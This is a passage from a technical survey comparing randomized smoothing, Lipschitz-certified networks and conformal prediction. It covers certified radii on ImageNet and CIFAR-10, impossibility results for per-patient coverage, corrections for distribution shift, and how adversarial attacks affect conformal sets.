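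### Limits for other kinds of change

Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest Euclidean radius that can be certified from the vote shares under normal noise, because for any longer change, some network with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A change of ε to each of d colour values has length ε√d, so the certified limit on ε is R/√d. For a full-size photograph √d is 388, so a Euclidean radius of 0.64 protects against changing every value by only 0.4 of a step. Protection against 8 steps would require a Euclidean radius of 12. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same vote, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the range from black to full brightness.

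*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes a line of negative results on smoothing, including one showing that other kinds of noise can't remove this obstacle. Avrim Blum and others proved in 2020 that, to certify a fixed change to every value for all possible networks, the noise in almost every colour value must grow at least in proportion to √d. In the same year, Aounon Kumar and others studied changes measured by the p-norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which equals Euclidean length when p = 2 and approaches the largest single change as p grows. They proved that for p above 2, the largest radius independent noise can certify shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

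These theorems allow for the worst network with the given vote shares, so extra information about the network could give a better result. Higher resolution also isn't always a disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues explain that an enlarged photograph can tolerate more noise because neighbouring values repeat the same information. Averaging blocks of 16 values cuts the noise by a factor of four, so a photograph with four times the width and height can tolerate four times the σ. The Euclidean radius then grows in proportion to √d, so the protection per value stays the same.

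Bound propagation remains the better choice on small images when every pixel value may change slightly. De Palma's network was certified robust on 35.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs against changes of up to 8/255 per value, which can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Even with extra training, the smoothed classifiers of Carlini and colleagues were certified on 35.5% at a Euclidean radius of only 1.

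### Attempts to avoid the sampling

Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at 110 seconds each would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares from a single run and uses conformal calibration to turn its predictions into radii. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over photographs like those in the calibration set, whereas Cohen's failure probability holds for each photograph separately, including one that an attacker chose.

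*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a linear approximation of the network near the photograph, and its computation is nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and radii measured by the sum of the absolute changes, it reports accuracies of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, against 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method. But the noise reaches far beyond the region where a linear approximation is accurate. The new radii are proven only if the calculation also bounds the approximation's error, so they are not directly comparable with Cohen's.

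### The two routes on ImageNet

| Method | Radius | Correct without attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, generated photographs | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, separate model | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
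| Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 79% | 64% |

Smoothing has much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt. It certifies a larger share of photographs at radius 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.14, and at radius 1 it certifies more than twice the share. The size of the lead is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so a 95% confidence interval for their 64% extends about 9 points to either side. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000, so the interval for their 54.3% extends about 3 points. Their classifier was also trained on more data than ImageNet alone, unlike LipNeXt, so part of the gap may come from the data rather than the method.

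These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test photographs. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) uses training data to compute a PAC-Bayes bound on a smoothed classifier's average error under any change to the input within a certified radius.

The Lipschitz certificate is a stronger guarantee than smoothing because, apart from rounding, it has no failure probability. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering this chance takes far more noisy copies. But the same number of copies can suffice if a slightly smaller radius is acceptable. With 100,000 copies, lowering the failure probability from 0.1% to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. For a class with 90%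 of the vote and σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.632 to 0.628.

The more serious objection to smoothing is the amount of computation it needs. A Lipschitz network produces an answer and its radius in one run, while the smoothed classifiers in the table took at least 10,000 runs per certificate. A hospital that examines a few hundred scans a day could do that many runs, but a car that has to classify every frame from its cameras could not. The car would have to accept the lower accuracy of a Lipschitz network or use a smoothed classifier that votes over a small number of runs, without a certificate for each frame.

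## Whether an interval can be valid for an individual case

A robustness certificate applies to one photograph, but the coverage of a conformal interval is an average over the whole population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that, given her age, family history and symptoms, a drug should lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The patient will take this as a statement about people like her, but a method with 95% marginal coverage could give wrong intervals to every patient under 25, as long as higher coverage among older patients kept the average at 95%.

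Suppose a hospital uses 90% intervals for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare form of a disease. If the intervals contain the outcome for 850 of the 900 other patients and for 50 of the 100 with the rare form, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 94.4% in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one. Ordinary split conformal intervals, which have the same width for everyone, produce these figures if the errors in each group are normally distributed and are about 2.8 times as large for patients with the rare form.

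### Why exact coverage for everyone needs infinite intervals

Conditional coverage of 90% means that the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome for a patient with any given features x. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement of the theorem, a method with conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. If the features include a continuous measurement such as weight, this applies to almost every patient.

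The proof compares the real population with a hypothetical one that differs only in a neighbourhood of x so small that one patient in a million falls inside it. In the hypothetical population, the outcome for patients in that neighbourhood is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a huge number M. A sample of 10,000 patients has a 99% chance of including nobody from the neighbourhood, and such a sample looks the same whichever population it came from.

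In the second population, the interval for x must contain at least 90% of the range from 0 to M on average. The two populations give different samples at most 1% of the time, so in the real population the interval must still contain at least 89% of that range on average. M can be as large as we like, so the expected length is infinite. If the outcome has known limits, the interval is finite but covers most of the range between them.

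Classifiers have the same problem. If every photograph in the neighbourhood were of a fox, the prediction set for x would have to include "fox" at least 89% of the time, and the same argument applies to every other label.

A method can meet the definition without using any data, by returning the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The theorem shows that no method with this guarantee returns sets of finite average length.

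### Coverage for every large group

A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients. Ordinary 99.5% intervals achieve this. They miss only 0.5% of all outcomes, so even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up 10% of patients, the miss rate in that group is 5%.

If errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone, these 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration cases to make them finite. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of patients, the hospital would need 99.95% intervals, which are 78% wider than 95% intervals and require at least 1,999 calibration cases.

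Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes very strange ones. If no two patients have exactly the same features, some set of feature values picks out the 10% of patients with the most extreme outcomes. Nobody could name this group in advance, but the guarantee still applies to it, so the intervals have to extend far enough to contain 95% of those outcomes. The proof makes this rigorous by replacing the population with a very long list of patients drawn from it, on which such a group can be written down. A sample of ordinary size almost never shows whether it came from the list or from the population.

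Patients probably care more about whether intervals are valid for people similar to them than for arbitrary groups. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider restricted classes of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given point. Their method computes a cutoff for each sufficiently large group and gives each patient the largest cutoff of any group she belongs to. This works well if the class has a small VC dimension compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest protected group. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For distance-based groups, it is one more than the number of features.

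Restricting the groups in this way doesn't help methods that assume only exchangeability if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of calibration cases. A full-size photograph has 150,528 features, so for groups based on distances between pixel values, the VC dimension is that high for any calibration set of up to about 75,000 photographs. Even for simple classes, Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the largest cutoff efficiently.

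### The average outcome is no easier

When single outcomes are very noisy, a doctor may prefer an interval for the patient's risk. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, requires only that such intervals contain the true risk for 90% of patients on average, so they may fail for some kinds of patient. The paper shows that, without assumptions about the data's distribution, even this requirement can force the intervals to stay wide however much data is collected.

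Suppose every patient in one population has a 50% risk of readmission, while in another, half the patients are certain to return and half are certain not to, with no pattern in their features. If no two patients share the same features, samples from the two populations look exactly alike. In the second population, each patient's true risk is 0 or 1 and equals the outcome. Barber proves that any distribution-free interval for the risk must therefore also be a valid prediction interval for the yes-or-no outcome. At the 90% level, Barber's formula gives a minimum average length of 0.9 if everyone's risk is 50%, and 0.75 if it is 20%. The formula does not depend on sample size, so more data cannot reduce the average length below these limits.

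Replacing the average with the median does not help. Dhruv Medarametla and Emmanuel Candès proved a similar impossibility result for the median in 2021, as Lee and Ren note in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025).

The argument fails when patients with identical features recur. If two such patients have different outcomes, their risk cannot have been 0 or 1. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, find that intervals for the average can shrink to zero only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. For 10,000 patients, the limit is 100 million. The limit grows with the square because matches depend on the number of pairs. 10,000 patients form about 50 million pairs, so with 100 million equally common inputs, the expected number of matching pairs is only about one half. Age in years,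 sex and ten yes-or-no diagnoses give about 200,000 combinations, well below the limit, but twenty diagnoses give about 210 million, which is above it.

When there is a small, fixed number of possible inputs, the analyst can estimate the average outcome for each one separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected length of the intervals then goes to zero as the amount of data grows, if the outcome is bounded. Without a bound, a huge outcome too rare to appear in the sample could still shift the average.

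### Groups named in advance

A hospital can define a few separate patient groups and calibrate the intervals for each group on its own cases. The rank argument then guarantees 90% coverage within each group, as long as the cases in that group are exchangeable. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite 90% interval, and many more for a stable one. Splitting patients by age, sex and diagnosis soon leaves too few cases in each group.

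The groups also cannot overlap, although a patient may be both elderly and diabetic. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) removes this restriction. Suppose each patient gets a value of +0.1 if the interval contains the outcome and −0.9 if it does not, so that the average is zero when coverage is 90%. Coverage is 90% for almost every possible input exactly when this average stays at zero under every weighting of patients by their features. Equal weights give marginal coverage, a weight of 1 for diabetics and 0 for everyone else gives coverage among diabetics, and weights that rise with age give coverage at a hospital with older patients. The method guarantees coverage under every non-negative weighting in a limited class that the analyst chooses.

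For overlapping groups, it works as follows:

1. Give each group an adjustable number, and set a patient's cutoff to the sum of the numbers for her groups.
2. Add the new patient to the calibration data with a trial outcome.
3. Fit the numbers with the percentile loss used in conformalized quantile regression.
4. Keep the trial outcome if its score is no larger than the patient's fitted cutoff, and repeat for other trial outcomes.

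At the best fit, no small change to the cutoffs lowers the loss. The slope of the loss along any weighting in the class is the weighted average of the +0.1s and −0.9s, so this average must be zero, apart from a small correction for scores exactly at the cutoff. The fit includes the new patient on the same terms as all the others, so exchangeability extends the result to her. A faster calculation finds the largest acceptable score directly, so the program does not have to try every outcome.

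The guarantee requires independent cases from one distribution and a class chosen in advance. If the scores vary continuously, coverage in a group exceeds 90% by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of cases. With ten groups and 9,999 cases, coverage in a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 91%. With 999 cases, the upper limit is 100%, so the intervals could be much too wide.

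Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on a 50-layer network that identifies which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. The network was trained on images from 37 laboratory experiments, and images from 14 others were used for calibration and testing. Small differences in laboratory conditions make the network more reliable on some experiments than on others. Coverage of the ordinary conformal sets varied widely across experiments and cell types, while the new method performed well on all of them. A second model estimated which experiment each image came from, so the method did not have to be given this information. However, the calibration and test images came from the same 14 experiments, so the result does not show how the method would perform on images from a new experiment.

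Including more weightings can make the prediction sets larger. In simulations, the sets grew as the researchers added features, even though none of the features were related to the outcome. If the class has more independent weightings than there are calibration cases, the method returns the whole number line.

For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the cutoff from varying too much. Coverage may then miss its target, but the method estimates by how much. On data about crime rates, the method estimated that coverage would be too low for communities with older populations and too high for those with high incomes. At the two points the researchers checked, the estimates closely matched measured coverage.

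### Limiting how unevenly the misses fall

Lee and Ren limit the root mean square of local miss rates instead of requiring 90% coverage under every weighting in a class. Each local rate is the miss rate in a neighbourhood around a randomly chosen patient, with closer patients counting more. The root mean square gives extra weight to large miss rates. In the hospital example, the miss rate is 50% for a tenth of patients and 5.6% for the rest, so the average is 10% but the root mean square is 16.7%. Intervals would have to be wider to keep the root mean square at 10%.

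If two independent patients come from the same neighbourhood, the probability that both their intervals miss is the square of the neighbourhood's miss rate. With 2,000 calibration cases, the program therefore forms 1,000 pairs, assigns each pair a random neighbourhood and gives more weight to pairs close to the neighbourhood's centre. It picks the smallest cutoff at which the weighted share of pairs with two misses, after an allowance for the new case, is at most 1%, the square of 10%. A random neighbourhood then has at most a 25% chance of a miss rate of 20% or more. If the program limited only the average miss rate to 10%, that chance could be as high as 50%.

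This guarantee requires independent cases and a rule for choosing neighbourhoods, but it doesn't require smoothness. However, the method uses a single cutoff for everyone. Lee and Ren simulated data in which the noise was five times as large in one part of the input range. With intervals of constant width, split conformal prediction missed too often for some inputs, probably those in the noisy part. The new method reduced these misses by widening every interval, so patients with predictable outcomes would get wider intervals than they need in order to protect the others. When the score already accounted for differences in noise, the two methods gave similar intervals.

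### Intervals that hold given the prediction

A network's output is a single number, so many patients with different features receive nearly the same prediction. *PICPIs* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid the impossibility theorems. It looks for ranges, such as 15% to 30%, where the share of patients who have the event, among all those whose predicted risk lies in the range, also lies in the range. A doctor can then report the shortest such range that contains a patient's predicted risk.

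The program tries every range on a grid and accepts a range if the observed share lies inside it by at least a safety margin. For a grid of whole percentage points and 95% confidence, the margin on each side is 22 points with 1,000 patients in the range and 7 points with 10,000. The ranges are valid provided only that the cases are independent and the network is fixed in advance. To prove that the ranges become narrow, Yang and colleagues also assume that the predictions are spread across the whole scale from 0 to 1. The widths then shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), down to a limit that depends on the network's average error.

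They compared several methods on simulated data with 20 features, where the true risks were known.

| Method | Average length | Contains the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width bins | 0.02 | 29% |
| New method | 0.11 | 79% |
| Simultaneous confidence intervals | 0.41 | 100% |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.87 | 100% |

The experiments used a version without the safety margin, which gives narrower ranges but loses the guarantee for new patients. Even with the margin, the guarantee applies to a group's average risk. If half of the patients with a predicted risk near 20% have a true risk of 5% and the other half have a true risk of 35%, a range from 15% to 30% is valid for the group because it contains their average risk of 20%, even though it doesn't contain any individual patient's true risk.

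### What smoothness can add

The populations in the impossibility proofs have outcomes that change abruptly between nearly identical patients. Most doctors would consider this unrealistic, and an analyst can rule it out by assuming that the average outcome varies smoothly, so that similar patients provide information about each other. Barber notes that if we average the outcomes of a suitable number of the most similar patients, the error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where d is the number of features and β is roughly the number of derivatives. Confidence intervals can shrink at the same rate.

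Halving the interval takes 32 times as many patients with three features and β = 1, and about 16,000 times as many with 24 features and β = 2. These increases would be smaller under Meng and Li's assumption that the function is made up of simpler ones.

The analyst also has to know how smooth the function is. Barber cites a 1997 result by Mark Low that a valid interval for one particular input cannot adapt to unknown smoothness. If the analyst assumes the function has one derivative, the interval is as wide as that assumption requires, even if the function has four. Intervals that may fail for a small share of inputs can adapt, but only to functions up to twice as smooth as assumed.

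Assuming equal noise for everyone helps more. Barber and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Lei and others for outcomes that scatter symmetrically around the average, in the same way for every patient. If the network also estimates the average well, ordinary split conformal intervals come close to the shortest possible, and their coverage is nearly right for each patient. But the assumption fails in the hospital's problem, where one group has much larger errors.

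False assumptions do less harm when they affect only the shape of the intervals. In conformalized quantile regression, coverage becomes correct for each patient in large samples if the estimated percentiles converge to the true ones, and the average guarantee holds even if they do not. Gibbs and colleagues found that with 650 calibration cases, coverage still missed its target under some weightings. A useful guarantee for one patient has to rest on the assumption itself, because data from 10,000 other patients cannot show whether she is the one in a million for whom it fails.

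## Whether guarantees survive changed data and deliberate attack

The limits in the last section apply even if future patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. In practice, the population may change, and some people may choose inputs to make the network fail. A conformal interval relies on new cases resembling the calibration cases, so its guarantee may fail in both situations. A robustness certificate covers even the most harmful change to a photograph, but only within its radius.

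A harmless change can be far outside that radius. Brightening every colour value of a full-size photograph by 5% of the full range changes it by a Euclidean distance of about 19, while the ImageNet certificates described earlier had radii of at most 3. But a tiny malicious change can make a conformal set miss the true label. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked ordinary conformal sets on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, coverage fell to nearly zero at very small radii.

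Changed data can do similar damage without an attacker. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested simple models of kidney disease on patients from a different source than the calibration cases. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients, but did so for only 22% to 25% of the new ones. Two of the models gave almost every patient a single label, which was wrong about three quarters of the time.

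### Reweighting when the mix of cases changes

Suppose 800 of last year's 1,000 calibration sales were flats and 200 were villas. Intervals of ±70,000 contained the price for 97.5% of the flats and 60% of the villas, or 90% overall. If half of next year's sales are villas, coverage falls to about 79%, even though neither type has become harder to price.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and others, corrects for such a change by weighting the calibration cases. Each weight is a likelihood ratio, which is how frequent the case's features are among new cases divided by how frequent they were among old ones. A villa gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a flat gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The program sorts the errors as before, but adds up weights instead of counting sales, and places the cutoff where the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new house's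 weight, with its unknown error treated as infinite. If the errors within each group follow a normal curve, the cutoff rises from 70,000 to about 107,000 and coverage returns to 90%.

The intervals now depend heavily on the 200 villas, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this estimate, the 1,000 weighted sales are equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones.

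The guarantee requires every kind of new case to also occur in the calibration data, and it is exact only if the analyst knows the likelihood ratio (*KMM-CP*, 2026). She usually has to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which doesn't require any new prices. The method also assumes that the relationship between features and price stays the same. If every house sells for 15% less next year and the mix of houses does not change, all the weights equal 1 and the correction has no effect.

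Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar method for label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes but the inputs that go with each outcome do not, for example when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

### How much coverage a change can cost

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Rina Foygel Barber and others, limits the loss of coverage for any kind of change. Imagine swapping the new sale with calibration sale i and computing all the errors again. If the sales are exchangeable, the swap does not affect the distribution of the list of errors. Otherwise, let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Coverage is then at least

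1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)

where wᵢ is the share of the total weight that sale i receives. The analyst chooses these weights in advance and can give less weight to sales that are probably less relevant.

Suppose she has 100 sales from each of the past 40 months, and dᵢ grows by 0.5 percentage points for each month of age. With equal weights, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 80%. If she reduces the weight by 10% for each month of age, the guarantee falls only to about 85%, but by the earlier rule of thumb, the 4,000 sales then count as only about 1,800.

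The example assumes that she knows the distances. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating them impractical without the formulas for the two distributions. The bound can also be much too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any single threshold, between the two distributions' shares of errors below it. This distance is often much smaller than total variation. For example, if next year's errors were rounded to the nearest 100, the total variation distance could reach its maximum of 1, while the share of errors below any threshold would hardly change.

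### Adjusting the interval after every forecast

If the true outcomes arrive soon after the forecasts, a program can correct its intervals without knowing how the data have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a working level αₜ, which they update after each forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a target error of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss. Three misses in a row would lower the level from 0.1 to 0.073, and the next interval would use the 92.7th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th.

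The long-run guarantee holds because the working level always stays between −0.01 and 1.01. If the level falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next forecast is a hit and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next forecast is a miss and the level falls. The level's total movement over T forecasts is 0.01 times the difference between the expected number of misses, 0.1T, and the actual number. Since this movement is at most 0.91, the average error rate must be within 91/T of 10%. That is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.91 points after 10,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses every outcome.

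But the method does not guarantee coverage for any single forecast. Suppose house prices suddenly change so much that every new error is larger than all the old ones, and the program keeps using the old errors. Starting from a working level of 0.1, it misses 12 times in a row before the level falls below zero. It then alternates between nine infinitely wide intervals and one miss. Average coverage approaches 90%, although none of these intervals is useful.

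Programs avoid this by also updating the list of past errors. Gibbs and Candès did so when they forecast the volatility of share prices, using a standard financial model and data from the last 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 shares and show results for four, which they chose because fixed intervals clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, for example, the fixed intervals often missed during the 2008 financial crisis. On all four shares, the adaptive method's coverage over periods of about two years varied no more than it would if misses occurred at random 10% of the time. The method also performed well on the other eight.

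### How to protect a conformal set against attack

In the earlier example, a prediction set contained every label with a softmax score of at least 0.3. If an attacker can alter the photograph to lower the score of the correct label, "wolf", from 0.9 to 0.2, the set will no longer contain "wolf". The rank argument doesn't apply to the altered photograph, because the attacker chose the change to give it an unusually large conformal score.

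Robust conformal prediction adds labels to the prediction set to allow for the largest change in score an attacker could cause. For each label, it computes a lower bound on the conformal score over all points within radius ε of the photograph it receives, and includes the label if this bound is below the usual cutoff. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a verifier to compute the bound and gives a short proof that the coverage guarantee holds under attack. The original photograph is within ε of the attacked one, so the bound is no higher than the original's score for the correct label. That score is below the cutoff with 90% probability, so the robust set contains the correct label at least as often.

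The limit is easier to compute for a network with a known Lipschitz constant. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) pass each class score through an S-shaped function with steepness set by a constant T. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, an input change of length ε moves the conformal score by at most ε/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the score moves by at most 0.05, so a cutoff of 0.7 becomes 0.75. The calculation takes almost no extra time.

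Smoothing provides a limit for networks whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that the ε/σ limit for a smoothed vote also applies, on the same Φ⁻¹ scale, to a conformal score averaged over noisy copies of the input. Asaf Gendler and others introduced this method in 2021 but did not account for the error in estimating the average from a limited number of copies. Jeary and colleagues report that later work found the guarantee invalid and corrected it, but that the corrected prediction sets often contained every label.

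*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) avoids the estimate by adding noise only once to each calibration photograph and each new one. Coverage then has the same worst case as a smoothed vote, so an attack of length r can lower it from β to Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ) at worst. To guarantee 90% coverage at r = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, the program therefore calibrates for 96.3%. The guarantee is an average over fresh noise, so it fails if the attacker knows in advance which noise the program will add.

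### Set sizes and coverage

All the sets in the table have a guaranteed coverage of at least 90% under attack. CIFAR-10 has ten labels and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Method | Photographs | Radius | Average number of labels | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, Massena and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 92.8% |
| Lipschitz, Massena and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.02 | 111 | 97.4% |
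| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 96.6% |
| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 10 | 100% |
| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.06 | 14 | 92.1% |
| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.25 | 34 | 96.4% |
| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 98 | 98.9% |
| One noisy copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

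Massena and colleagues compared the Lipschitz method with a smoothing method that averages over 1,024 noisy copies, and the Lipschitz method did better. On ImageNet, the smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels. On CIFAR-10, with the same network, the Lipschitz method was about 260 times as fast and gave sets of 1.9 labels instead of 2.3. The newer method, which uses one noisy copy, returned much smaller ImageNet sets at three times the radius. But that result is not fully comparable with the Lipschitz result, because the networks differ and the Lipschitz limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the program.

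Even the smaller sets are of limited use. At radius 0.25, only 8% of the ImageNet sets had at most one label. Larger radii also require more calibration data. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.75 requires calibrating for 99.7% coverage, which is impossible with the roughly 205 calibration photographs used, so every set contains all ten labels.

An analyst who prefers small sets can keep using ordinary sets and measure how much an attack could lower their coverage. Massena and colleagues use additional labelled photographs to compute a lower limit on coverage under attack, which holds for all radii at once with high probability. They also consider an attacker who changes the calibration data. With 4,750 calibration photographs from CIFAR-10, protecting against changes of length 0.25 to any 50 of them raised the average set size only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

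A robust set still guarantees only average coverage, and an attacker may try to make the sets larger instead of breaking coverage. The sets may then still contain the right label, but with so many others that they are useless. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that its certificates do not prevent this. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes such an attack, which does not require knowing the chosen coverage level.

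Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, combine a certificate with conformal calibration in another way. Their program approves or rejects a network's answer after one noisy run. Under attack, it approves a changed answer for at most 5% of inputs on average. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, it approved 56% of answers, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing, which used 1,950 runs for each certificate. If it also approves 56% under attack, the attack could have changed up to 9% of the approved answers. The guarantee holds only if the original photographs resemble the calibration photographs and the attacker stays within the radius.

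### Changes that no method covers

Each of these repairs needs some information about the change, such as the new mix of inputs, a limit on how far the distribution has moved, a steady supply of outcomes or the size of an attack. Without any of these, no method can guarantee useful intervals, for a reason similar to the one for individual patients. If next year's houses look like last year's but sell for twice as much, nothing in the old sales or the new houses' features shows this before the first new prices arrive. An interval that allowed for every such possibility would be infinitely wide. A certificate does not help either, because it concerns the network's answer and not the market. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that nobody has yet linked robustness to small input changes with robustness to changes in the distribution.

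### Detecting failures in use

Once outcomes arrive, an analyst can count misses. With 90% coverage, the chance of 20 or more misses in 100 independent forecasts is about 0.2%, so that many would be strong evidence of a problem. Counting from a fixed starting date can overlook coverage that rises and falls, because the high and low periods cancel out. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) therefore uses the largest deviation over many blocks of forecasts.

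When outcomes take months to arrive, monitors have to rely on the network's inputs and outputs, but detecting a change in these does not necessarily show how harmful it is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied standard detectors to eight forecasting tasks affected by COVID-19. The detectors found a change in all eight, but the correlation between their readings and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. A model's reliance on its single most important feature was a better warning sign, with a correlation of 0.85 with the severity of failure across 16 tasks (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). The models included boosted decision trees, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

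Some monitors limit the chance of a false alarm. A conformal test martingale, for example, starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that new scores will differ from the calibration scores. If the data are exchangeable and the bets are fair, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this method on classifiers that flag harmful text. With one setting, the monitor detected every change for one type of network but only 57% to 77% of changes for another. The monitor reused the same 500 calibration scores throughout, and the paper does not prove that the bets remain fair under such reuse, so it checked the false-alarm limit only by experiment.

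The monitor's own assumptions can also fail. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting systems that keep adapting while in use. Errors in successive forecasts are often related, and adaptation can strengthen the relationship. The scores the monitor receives are then not exchangeable even if the world has not changed, so the monitor may raise false alarms more often than its guarantee allows.

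## Whether a robustness certificate is worth its price

A robustness certificate holds against every attack within its radius, even if the attacker knows the network. Providing one lowers accuracy, requires more computation, or both. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that developers get little security in return. Cullen and colleagues fear that users will take a certificate as proof that an answer is safe to rely on, when it proves only that small changes to the input won't change the answer.

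### Certificates for wrong answers

The simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose it answers "cat" with 75% probability and "dog" with 25%, whatever the photograph shows. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, "cat" wins every vote, and every photograph gets a certified radius of about 0.34. These certificates are all true, because no change to a photograph can alter the result, but if half of the photographs show dogs, half of the certified answers are wrong.

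A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, so researchers report certified accuracy, which counts a certificate only if the answer is also correct. Such a classifier would score 50% on cats and dogs, and 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But certified accuracy can only be computed for photographs with known labels, so someone who submits a new photograph sees only the answer and the radius.

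An attacked photograph can get a certificate too. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies 0.3 from the boundary between "cat" and "dog". If an attacker moves it a distance of 1 straight across the boundary, it lands 0.7 inside the "dog" region, where the answer "dog" may get a certified radius of up to 0.7. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and for an attacked photograph that answer may be the correct one. Attacked photographs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this.

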